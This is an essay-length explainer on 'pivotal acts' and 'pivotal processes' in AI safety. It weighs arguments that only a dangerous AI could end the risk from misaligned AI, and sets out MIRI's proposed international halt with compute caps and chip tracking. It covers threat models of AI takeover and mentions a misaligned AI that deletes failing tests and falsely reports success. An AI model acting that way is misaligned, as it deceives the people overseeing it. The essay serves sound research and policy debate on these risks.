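# Why use an AI to help achieve a pivotal process instead of relying on human effort alone

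## What a pivotal process is and why anyone seeks one

A pivotal process is a series of actions by many people and institutions that together make it unlikely that anyone will cause a catastrophe by building an AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. The idea comes from researchers who think a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone, and that no single developer's caution would prevent this, because a less careful developer could follow. Several of them have expected to need an AI's help to carry out such a process.

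Wanting an AI's help with a pivotal process is odd, because the AI seems unnecessary if people can make the change themselves, and if they can't, an AI that can may be powerful enough to cause the catastrophe they fear. Fire crews face a small version of the same choice in a dry forest. If they can dig a firebreak by hand in time, they have no reason to light anything. If digging is too slow, they can burn a strip of ground ahead of the main fire, but that burn may spread out of control.

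### Why one careful developer is not enough

An AI is *aligned* if it does what its operators intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. If a programmer asks an AI to make a faulty program pass its tests, an aligned AI repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and report success. The damage is small, and the programmer can try again. The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, and still more capable systems, called superintelligences, which would outthink people altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000, expects humanity to build smarter-than-human systems soon. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that rushing ahead would very likely cause human extinction, mainly because the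 technical understanding of how to align such systems is far from sufficient.

The case for a pivot also depends on other teams, because even if the first team to build AGI aligns it correctly, the others may not. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the transcript of an online conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that in the best case a handful of actors would have AGI to themselves for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have code that destroys the world once someone turns its intelligence up far enough. So somebody has to use the interval to do something that constrains later builders too. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. It applies to any lead that eventually runs out, provided that some later builder fails at alignment and nobody stops them.

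The *acute risk period* is the time when some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building misaligned AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The world would be in this period if five companies could each build a superintelligence and no authority could stop the least careful of them. The period would be over if inspectors could find and close any unsafe project before it finished, even if all five companies still existed.

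The need for a pivotal outcome depends on how hard alignment is, which remains in dispute. Ngo told Yudkowsky that he was uncertain across a broad range of possibilities, and that the previous decade's evidence on some important variables suggested an easier problem. If alignment became so easy and natural that even careless developers got it right, the acute risk period would end without anyone planning it. People who seek a pivotal outcome think this will not happen, or at least that it would be reckless to count on it.

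### What counts as pivotal

A *pivotal outcome* is a lasting change in the world after which no actor is likely to cause a catastrophe by building misaligned AI. A worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI would qualify, if governments could enforce it for as long as the danger lasted. Most of the vocabulary comes from the online reference site Arbital. Its article *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It also warns readers against stretching the term, which people may be tempted to do so that their favourite projects count.

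According to Arbital, neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market is pivotal. A cure for cancer would be wonderful, but the next AI project would be just as dangerous. Projects are harder to judge when their supporters can describe some way they would affect AI. Arbital discusses a machine that only proves theorems people have chosen beforehand. It would advance mathematics, which can help alignment research, but mathematical progress has many other sources, so the machine's contribution is unlikely to decide the outcome.

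Arbital's example of something that does count as pivotal is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would have about 190 years to think in a calendar week, and none of the copies would exist without the AI. Arbital concedes that they might still fail to solve alignment. Under the stricter definition of a pivotal outcome given above, copying them is only a step, because it stops nobody by itself and matters in the end only if their discoveries keep later builders from disaster. Arbital's definition is broader because it also counts drastic changes in the odds. Raising the share of superintelligences that turn out well from 10% to 90% would be pivotal in its sense, but raising the chance of a good result from 50% to 51% would not, though it would be highly desirable.

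Much of the confusion about the term "pivotal act" is over whether delaying AGI counts. Raemon (2022), a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people had begun to use the term for anything that postpones AGI by a few years or decades. Delay alone only postpones the danger, but one reply to the post allowed that six years could be enough if somebody had a second plan for turning that time into lasting safety.

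Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is an AI that builds self-replicating, molecular-scale machines, which spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of processor on which companies train AI. He offers this as a rough gauge of how much power a real pivotal act would take, and says he does not plan to do it. Melting the processors once would not be enough, because manufacturers would make more, so the machines would have to stay on and melt the replacements.

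Until late 2021, Yudkowsky and others applied "pivotal" to disasters as well as rescues, so older texts may call a misaligned AI taking over the universe a pivotal event. Arbital now calls such disasters existential catastrophes and keeps "pivotal" for good events. The definitions here follow the newer usage.

### One actor or many

A *pivotal act* is a single large action by one actor that brings about a pivotal outcome. For example, it would be a pivotal act if one company used its AI to permanently disable its rivals' hardware and no new rival could ever replace them. A *pivotal process* brings about the same kind of outcome through many actions. For example, several states might pass and enforce limits on training, chipmakers might build in a way to check compliance, and companies might open their data centres to inspectors. The AI researcher Andrew Critch drew the distinction in two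 2022 posts.

He began by attacking the single act. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, set out an argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

- AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
- If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI in the end.
- Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

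Critch accepts both premises, except that he says the world, rather than the group, allows the other projects to continue. He denies that the conclusion follows, because the premises don't require the people who build the AI to do everything else as well. A company will probably develop surprising capabilities well before it has AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

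Critch also objects that the plan would do harm before anyone carried it out. A laboratory that intends to disable its rivals has to recruit people willing to take part, and such people will tend to distrust outsiders and eventually one another. As staff leave, outsiders learn of the plan. The rivals then fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. Critch does think humanity should have some way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI companies planning to build them.

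A commenter on the post replied that the choice between a single act and joint action should depend on which aim would reduce the chance of extinction more, and that a list of costs does not settle this. The commenter thought the single act was several orders of magnitude likelier to succeed, even allowing for frightened rivals. It is fair to ask for that comparison, but the estimate is one person's impression, and another commenter raised a problem for it. A team that had just destroyed the world's AI hardware would have every government on Earth as its enemy, so it would need an AI capable of defeating all their armed forces, and would probably end up having to govern.

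In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argued that humanity does need a large change of course, but that it is a mistake to seek all of it from one person, institution or AI system. When many institutions each make part of the change, they can proceed piece by piece, and no one has to fear that a single laboratory is about to alter the whole world at once. He argued that such a process was safer and more practical to attempt, but did not predict that it would succeed.

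Critch illustrated his idea with a distributed network of devices that shut down hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky was unimpressed, and asked in the comments who would operate the network, how they would watch every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen a frightening example on purpose, because vague proposals sound less frightening than they are. His objection is a strong one against anyone who assumes a "process" must be gentle. A worldwide limit on AI constrains people whether one company imposes it or forty states do. The number of actors affects how many of those constrained have agreed to it, and how much depends on one actor's judgement being right.

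People also disagree about how large the steps must be. One commenter on Raemon's post compared AI to a nuclear power station, where most of the safety comes from many layers of precaution and very little from heroic intervention. Another replied that AGI leads to catastrophe by default, and that gradual drift will not lead from there to a good future without some large, deliberate event. By definition, a pivotal process can consist of small steps, as long as together they end the acute risk period. A further comment said that many plans sound helpful but would not end that period even if people carried out all of them together.

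### How the debate developed

The Arbital entry dates from 2015, but Raemon recalls hearing people discuss the term only from 2020. The term spread after MIRI published a series of conversations about alignment, which began in November 2021 with an exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky. In a later conversation, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts* (2022), Ngo suggested that governments might track and restrict computing power. Yudkowsky pointed to the treaties against biological weapons, which had failed. Carl Shulman explained that those treaties had no provisions for verification, while the nuclear and chemical treaties had them and had worked. He and Yudkowsky could both easily imagine governments signing an unenforced statement of principles on AI and then building AGI anyway.

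Yudkowsky put his position most starkly in the 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", where he claimed that there are no *pivotal weak acts*. A pivotal weak act would be a pivotal act that a *passively safe* AI could carry out and that people could not carry out without it. An AI is passively safe if, like Google Maps, it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even when misaligned. Critch quoted the passage, agreed with it, and took it as a reason why no single actor should attempt a pivotal outcome at all.

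Several participants have since turned towards international agreements. In 2023, MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its policy aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI staff members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes terms for one. The search for a pivotal act has not quite stopped. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page includes a September 2024 question about whether metal-decomposing bacteria would make a pivotal weak act, and an August 2025 essay that offers an improved version of the pivotal act.

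Yudkowsky justified bringing in an AI by telling Ngo that if the necessary act did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, and that he knew of no such act. This reasoning concerns *cognitive work*, which is the thinking that a task requires, such as discovery, design, planning, checking and persuading. For an arms treaty, cognitive work includes devising an inspection method that cheats cannot evade, but not driving the inspectors to the site. Whether to use an AI for a pivotal process therefore depends on what cognitive work the outcome needs that people cannot do alone, or cannot do in time, and on whether an AI that can do that work is safe to run. There is good reason to use one only if it would help and is safe enough.

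## The argument that an AI strong enough to help is strong enough to do harm

Yudkowsky made his case against pivotal weak acts in pieces, some of them in the 2021 conversation with Ngo and the rest in "AGI Ruin", which is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Together the pieces form an argument with four premises:

1. Once a few actors can build an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, others will soon be able to, so something must stop them in time.
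2. People cannot do this unaided, because if they could, they could do it now.
3. So any AI they use for it must do cognitive work that people cannot do.
4. An AI that can do such work can also cause a catastrophe.

If all this is true, no pivotal weak act exists, and people must align the AI before they use it.

Suppose, for example, that the only way to stop every unsafe project were to release microscopic machines that find and destroy AI processors. No engineer can design such machines, so an AI would have to. But that AI could probably also design machines that find and kill people, and its operators would be safe only if killing them served none of its goals.

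### Where the premises come from

The time limit depends on how fast dangerous AI would spread. In the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the best case was a window of three months to two years, and it assumed that people had already overcome many other social difficulties. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to. He wrote that GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors will gain the same ability. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. For example, even if nobody made better chips, a new algorithm that cut the computing power needed by nine tenths would let a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips do what the leader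 did.

He gives no calculation for these figures, which express his impression that the gap will be short, and elsewhere in the essay he puts it at six months or a year. A short gap matters more the longer a pivotal outcome takes, since two years is ample for an act that takes a week but far too little for a treaty that takes ten years.

The claim that people cannot manage alone has less support. Yudkowsky told Ngo only that he knew of no act they could do unaided. In "AGI Ruin" he added a reason: the other actors don't want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as the people who would try to stop them. He concluded that those people must rely on an AI that can do things they were not close to working out for themselves.

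Ngo described ways to build a capable but limited system. For instance, its makers might train it only on scientific experiments lasting hours or days, so that it would lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits were among the obvious precautions, but he did not think that all of them together would make a pivotal act safe. He then asked what anyone would do with an AI weakened like this, and said that he could build a very safe rock if a rock could save the world.

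In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that people keep suggesting developers use AI only for some task that seems safe, and that he nearly always has one of two answers. Either the task takes powerful thinking that isn't passively safe, or, more commonly, doing it would not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His example of the second kind was having GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate.

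That leaves systems that could kill everyone but don't. Yudkowsky compares them to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the features that control the reaction. Developers would need to get the AI's safety features right before running it at full strength, since a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

He sets a low bar for "aligned". He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. He says researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His argument therefore allows for an AI that helps if people solve alignment in time, but he thinks they are not on course to do so.

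### What "burn all GPUs" measures

Yudkowsky uses the example of destroying the world's GPUs to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, not to propose a plan. He believes that every known pivotal act is outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people will discuss as serious policy, and he expects that to remain true. He therefore chose an example he could disown, so that when someone objects that burning the GPUs is outrageous, he can answer that he doesn't propose it.

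He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required. It must be an overestimate, because if no act requiring less power would work, he would have to recommend burning the GPUs. But if it were a large overestimate, we could learn nothing from it about how much power a real pivotal act requires.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how someone could use a proposal to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding ideas fail this test because the system either couldn't do anything so powerful or would be hard to align if it could. For instance, an AI that only summarises documents might pass every safety check, but the other laboratories would carry on as before.

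This test is probably too severe, by Yudkowsky's own account. He told Ngo that melting the GPUs was far from the easiest pivotal act to align, because the machines would have to work in the open world among countless complications, and that he had something more alignable in mind. A method that failed on the GPU-burner might therefore succeed on the act he would choose. He didn't name that act to Ngo or in "AGI Ruin", so nobody else can check how mild an overestimate the GPU-burner is.

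In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, offered an example that would destroy much less property. An AGI would build detailed, fast-running emulations of human brains, and thousands of copies of humanity's best thinkers would then monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. But no one can build such emulations today, so the plan still needs an AGI to build them, and that AGI is no closer to being passively safe.

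In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the whole exercise. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming force and uses it for one limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano argued that the same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. If he is right, aligning the AI does not remove the danger in the fourth premise, because an AI that does exactly what its operators intend is still dangerous to everyone who disagrees with them.

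### What it means that people cannot do it

The logic is weakest where the argument moves from what people cannot do to what the AI must do. People may be unable to stop dangerous projects for at least four reasons:

- **They lack insight.** Nobody knows how to design a machine that seeks out and melts processors.
- **They lack labour.** Inspectors might know how to search one data centre's records for a forbidden training run, but have too few staff to search them all.
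- **They lack time.** Engineers might be able to design a tamper-proof monitoring chip in eight years when they have two.
- **They lack agreement.** A government might understand exactly how to limit training and refuse to do it.

The AI must do thinking that people cannot do only if human effort falls short for lack of insight. If labour is short, an AI that reads records as well as an ordinary inspector would help, because operators could run many copies of it. If time is short, an AI that does familiar engineering work quickly would help. If governments do not agree, better thinking may achieve nothing, since a government that refuses may already understand the problem.

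"AGI Ruin" treats a lack of agreement as if it were a lack of insight. Yudkowsky explains that people can't solve the problem because other actors oppose them, then infers that they need an AI that can think of things they could not. His reasoning seems to be that opponents of equal ability can counter any plan people devise, so only a plan that neither side could think of would break the deadlock. That doesn't hold if the opponents can be outnumbered or bargained with, or if they change their minds when the danger becomes plainer. His argument therefore depends on the political assumption that none of these things could happen in time.

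A defender of the argument could reply that enough ordinary labour is dangerous too. A million misaligned copies of a competent engineer, working day and night, might do enormous harm even if no copy ever had a thought that was beyond a person. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument's premise. The danger now comes from the number of copies and what they can reach, and operators can limit both without making each copy less intelligent.

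Another problem with the phrase "they could do it now" is that the deadline is in the future. People who can't stop AI projects today may be able to when the danger is closer and they have better tools. Ngo expected people to use roughly human-level AI to create great wealth and many scientific advances, and to take AGI much more seriously by then. Christiano went further, writing that by the time an AI can overpower humanity with molecular machines, earlier systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. In the second case, the people who need a pivotal outcome will be much better equipped than people are now.

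Yudkowsky told Ngo that the world would probably spend less than five years with roughly human-level AGI before someone could make the same technology powerful enough to destroy it, though he admitted he might be surprised. Even on his estimate, a few years with such tools could change what people can do. We can't tell from the present how much, so the fact that nobody can stop AI projects now isn't strong enough evidence for the second premise.

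### What a failed search can show

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence that no pivotal weak act exists is that people have looked for one and nobody has named one.

A failed search is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist the more likely the search was to find it if it did. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a pivotal weak act exists. If the search had a 60% chance of finding an existing one, its failure lowers the probability to about 29%. If the search had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to about 47%.

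This search may have been poor. Bensinger guessed that most people who think a pivotal act is necessary are unwilling to discuss their thoughts because they fear the reaction, and Yudkowsky kept his preferred act private. People can search in private, but then nobody else can improve a promising idea or notice when they reject one too quickly.

Yudkowsky also supports his claim by arguing that preventing every other AGI from coming into existence takes a great deal of power, and that nothing able to do it is weak enough to be safe. It surely does take a great deal of power, but not all power comes from thinking. A government can close a data centre through its courts and police, without AI. If it lacked only a reliable way to find hidden data centres, an AI could supply the method without holding any of the government's power. To show that no weak AI could be enough, one would have to show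 that supplying what people lack always takes dangerous ability.

Some readers of "AGI Ruin" argued that this follows from the definitions. An AI weak enough to be safe without alignment can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it, they reasoned, so people would never need it. This argument treats ability as a single scale on which the AI is either below people or above them. A pocket calculator doesn't help to end the acute risk period, but it does arithmetic faster than any committed group of people without being dangerous. Exceeding human ability therefore doesn't by itself make a tool dangerous, so the fourth premise has to be about the particular work a pivotal outcome needs.

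Yudkowsky accepted as much when Ngo asked about mathematics. He said that if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, there would be a plausible way to survive. Developers could build a shallow system that found the proof by memorising huge numbers of patterns and searching through them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out, and he said that a real pivotal act of that kind would immediately become the obvious thing to work on. He objected that no such act exists. The fourth premise therefore depends on what a pivotal act happens to require, as well as on the nature of intelligence.

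People who searched for a pivotal weak act were looking for one action that would end the danger by itself, but they may instead need a pivotal process, in which each contribution can be too small to do that. A passively safe AI might speed up the design of monitoring chips, check data centre records for inspectors, and help researchers find flaws in a rival's safety case, and none of these would count as a pivotal weak act. The dilemma applies to a process only if at least one irreplaceable step requires a dangerous AI.

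### Whether anything decisive has to happen

All of this assumes that something must stop later builders. The first premise combines two claims, that dangerous AI will spread and that someone must therefore prevent others from building it. The second doesn't follow directly from the first. Few people in this debate dispute that dangerous AI will spread. Even Christiano agrees that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy, which needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

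The world might instead let others build dangerous AI and defend itself against the results. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that this would fail in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees the remaining options as extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, or relying on a friendly AGI that people can't correct. The second option would make alignment even more important, because nobody could fix a mistake afterwards.

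*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* explains that attackers have often had the advantage because they need only one weak point, while a defender must protect them all. But it leaves open whether AI will favour the defender in a given domain. If AI decisively favours defenders in the domains that matter most, the world would rely less on agreements to pause. AI might favour defenders in software, since they could use a good AI to repair flaws before attackers see the program. It might not favour them against a new virus, because people can't repair their bodies in advance in the same way. So Byrnes gives good reason to expect defence to fail somewhere, which would be enough for a catastrophe, but the balance varies with the kind of attack.

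Christiano rejects the need for a decisive step more directly. He argues that AI could greatly reduce the risk without any particular act being pivotal. Aligned systems could advance alignment research or demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, aligned systems might secure a large stock of badly protected computers before a rogue system could take them over.

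Partial reductions in risk add up to lasting safety only if they continue until almost no risk is left. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% this year, and research, regulation and better defences together halve it every year after that, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 81%, even though no year contains a decisive event. If people instead cut the yearly risk from 10% to 5% and made no further progress, the chance of getting through fifty years would be only about 8%, and it would keep falling after that.

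If they do continue that far, they amount to a pivotal process. So Christiano can be right about acts even if the world still needs a pivotal outcome. His view does weaken the dilemma, because work shared among many people and systems over many years may include no single task hard enough to require a dangerous AI.

A critic in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* similarly challenged readers to name any pivotal act from the past three billion years. The critic also thought that ordinary incentives might help, though not necessarily enough. Developers may come to want alignment for its commercial value, because aligned systems perform better or because alignment tools help in designing competitive ones. The reply was that AGI is new and has its own causes and effects, so the absence of past pivotal acts is little evidence about whether people will need one. That seems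 right, because even if large changes are usually gradual, it doesn't follow that a gradual change is adequate when the danger is sudden.

In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a critic suggested that people who think catastrophe is very likely will favour dramatic acts because they have little to lose from a gamble. Bensinger replied that a pivotal act is less like a gamble than like a particular key for a particular lock. He thinks good outcomes are so constrained that people have to get many specific things right.

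The comparison matters because a key with most of its teeth cut correctly still won't open the lock. If twenty companies could each build a catastrophic AI and an agreement restrained nineteen of them, this would be a large gain on Christiano's view, because there would be fewer chances for disaster and more time for research. On Bensinger's view, the agreement would only delay disaster, since the twentieth company would still build its AI. Which view is correct depends on how soon the last company would succeed and what the others could do with the time.

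Bensinger said that people should choose a pivotal process if it turned out to be the option most likely to succeed, but he pointed out that a plan with more parts has more places to fail. He also argued that a project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself without making the world any less likely to suffer one. Similarly, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators banned some tests, which reduced the harm that faulty tests might do, but the lack of testing did far more harm. The critic gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance of being how humanity is saved, if it is saved.

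These numbers are personal impressions, but the reasons behind them are easier to compare. Bensinger expects AGI to be a distinct invention that arrives at a particular time and is extremely powerful from the start, which would leave little room for gradual improvement. Christiano expects slightly less impressive systems to come before each impressive one, giving people time to learn and respond. Partial measures have time to accumulate if Christiano is right about the pace, but if capabilities jump, only the measures already in place will matter.

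Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind were also sceptical of decisive acts. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight of them, who spoke for themselves and not for the company. In the discussion that followed, a team member wrote that most of them would give a low probability to a pivotal act being necessary, where a pivotal act is a discrete action by a small group that transforms the situation. That definition excludes action by many governments, so their answer doesn't settle whether a pivotal process is necessary.

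Christiano's alternative still begins with aligned AI systems, but it doesn't require any one of them to be powerful enough to end the danger in a single action. A weaker system may be easier to align, and easier to correct if alignment fails.

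## What people could achieve without AI

When Yudkowsky says that people can't end the acute risk period without AI, he might mean that they lack the ability, that they have it but won't use it, or that using it would have unacceptable consequences. A smarter AI is an obvious solution only to the first problem.

In a forum discussion in late 2021, one participant said that people could already launch a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth. The United States and Russia have had enough missiles for decades. Another participant replied that within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories, or improved their algorithms enough to build AGI on the surviving chips. The first participant answered that the delay could still be worthwhile. If AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, another ten years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve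 alignment.

People could bomb the factories without AI's help, but that wouldn't solve the problem. No government is willing to do it, it would kill huge numbers of people and probably start a wider war, and the survivors would have no plan for using the delay. A workable plan without AI has to be one that people would agree to, could live with afterwards, and could keep up for as long as the danger lasts. Those who think such a plan exists usually propose an international halt to dangerous AI development, during which people would spend decades on alignment research. Some also propose human enhancement, which means raising people's intelligence by biological or other means so that they can solve harder problems.

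### An international halt

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the danger from superintelligence, calls for a worldwide ban on developing it and tight control over the things needed to build it. Most urgently, it asks for an "off switch". Governments would identify who is building advanced AI, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI hopes the off switch will appeal to people who don't support a ban, because governments could also use it in a smaller emergency, such as AIs stuck in a loop that clogs the internet with traffic.

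Under the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025, the United States and China would lead as the first members of an executive council. Other states would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. Both leaders need to take part because others would soon catch up if fewer countries paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

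Most of the monitoring concerns computing power, which the draft measures in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² FLOP. Developers would need approval and supervision to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody could use more. The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using the models they already have.

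Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. They would trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections, and follow new ones from the few factories that make them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

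An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second during intensive training. The limit is so small because sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would reach 10²² in about a week, though, so inspectors would need other evidence to catch a small unapproved run.

These figures hold only if algorithms stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, after four years sixteen chips could do in nine days what used to take them two years. Eventually home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computing power by a factor of seven.

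For this reason the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, though Scher and colleagues say they take no pleasure in restricting research. They think governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest secret research.

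A country that openly broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt its project by other means, presumably including sabotage and force. Yudkowsky's question about what happens to countries that refuse therefore still applies, but under the draft a coalition of states would deal with them instead of a single laboratory.

The draft lets existing chips survive, so a country could leave the agreement and race. If the members dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to intervene. Physically, this resembles the plan to bomb the factories, but nobody would have to die because the owners would have agreed. It could also last, because inspectors would still be there when somebody tried to rebuild.

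Scher and colleagues, who designed the agreement, believe it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but nobody has tried the whole system. Chips that can reliably report how their owners use them are at an early stage of development, so inspectors would at first need constant physical access. Secret research is harder to find than a data centre. Still, the agreement requires no discovery that is clearly beyond people, and governments already inspect nuclear facilities, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. AI might make verification cheaper, but the agreement doesn't depend on it.

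People may lose this ability if they wait, because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities once they see how valuable AI is to them. The draft also assumes that nobody has yet trained a system that could cause a catastrophe. Once such a system exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which takes more intrusive measures.

### Decades of research by people

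How much a halt helps depends on what people do with the time. Scher and colleagues would lift it once alignment research had been solving its problems successfully for years, experts agreed on which methods work, and a globally monitored project could proceed carefully. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades. MIRI can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers.

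In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would discover which ideas really work. He treats the shortage of time and the need to succeed on the first critical try as separate difficulties, and says that either would be an enormous threat to humanity by historical standards. A halt removes only the shortage of time. Researchers could experiment on existing models and on small new ones, but they couldn't build a superintelligence to see whether their method had aligned it.

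Even with plenty of time, people working on alignment without AI help could safely test their methods only on weak systems. They would learn something from these tests, but Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems to appear only in systems powerful enough that a failure would kill everyone. For example, operators can't find out what an AI would do if it could escape by testing one that can't.

How much this limits the research depends on how suddenly those problems appear. If each system resembles the slightly weaker one before it, people could end the halt in stages, testing each new system under supervision before permitting the next. The monitored project in the draft suggests an ending like this. If the important problems arrive all at once, people would need a theory good enough to predict them, and nobody knows how long it would take to develop one.

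MIRI thinks money is a poor substitute for time, and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution that works. Somebody would have to pick out experts who can recognise a fatal flaw from among people with strong reasons to oversell their own ideas. Those experts would then need the authority to reject every proposal if all of them were bad. MIRI thinks too few such people exist.

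MIRI cites OpenAI as an example of how companies treat the problem. OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. But one company's behaviour in a race is weak evidence of what researchers would do in a halt, when they would have no rival to beat. MIRI's worry that people might not recognise a correct answer is harder to dismiss. More time gives people more chances to find flaws, but even a century would not be enough if no one could tell a sound proposal from an unsound one.

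### Making people more intelligent

If the difficulty is recognising a correct answer, better researchers may help more than additional ones. This is the argument for human enhancement. Arbital's 2021 list of pivotal events included enhancement that would make the best enhanced people significantly and qualitatively smarter than anyone unenhanced. It classed an extremely expensive treatment that adds five IQ points, and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very clever, as not pivotal. A gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 was a borderline case, perhaps because it would produce many more competent people but no exceptional ones.

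One method is to select embryos. Parents using in vitro fertilisation could have a laboratory read the genes of several embryos, then implant the one predicted to grow into the most intelligent adult. The gain depends on how much the predictions differ between embryos from the same parents. If the predictions have a standard deviation of three IQ points, the highest of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, an expected gain of 4.6 points. That is close to Arbital's example of an enhancement that isn't pivotal.

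Better predictions and repeated selection over several generations would both increase the gain. But good predictors are hard to make. One project received a $20,000 grant to build an open-source predictor of intelligence, and its funder expected the results to be only weakly related to anyone's actual IQ.

Selection is also slow. A child conceived in 2027 would probably not do independent research until about 2052, and a second round of selection could add another generation. Treatments for adults, such as gene therapy or brain implants, would be much faster if they worked, but nobody has shown that they can make a very capable scientist significantly more capable.

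People could also try to build Bensinger's fast-running brain emulations without an AGI. They would have to scan and understand a brain in great detail. According to Arbital's list, such a scan might reveal the brain's own algorithms, which developers could use to build a new kind of misaligned AI before anyone had a working emulation.

People also disagree about whether enhancing human intelligence would turn out well. In a forum argument, a critic said that intelligence isn't wisdom, and that some fool would probably use the enhancement to build AGI faster. A supporter replied that it should also enhance wisdom and self-control, and that its inventor should use it to solve alignment, not hand it out to unchecked fools. But the inventor would then be deciding who is fit to be enhanced, which is open to much the same objection as a laboratory deciding the future by itself. A halt to AGI development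 would reduce the danger by making it illegal for anyone, however intelligent, to build AGI. Enhancement is therefore more useful during a long halt than as a substitute for one.

### Why some supporters of pivotal acts changed their minds

In 2022 Bensinger defended the idea of a pivotal act. By 2025 he was the main writer of *The Problem*, which asks governments to halt AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leading figure at MIRI, reviewed it.

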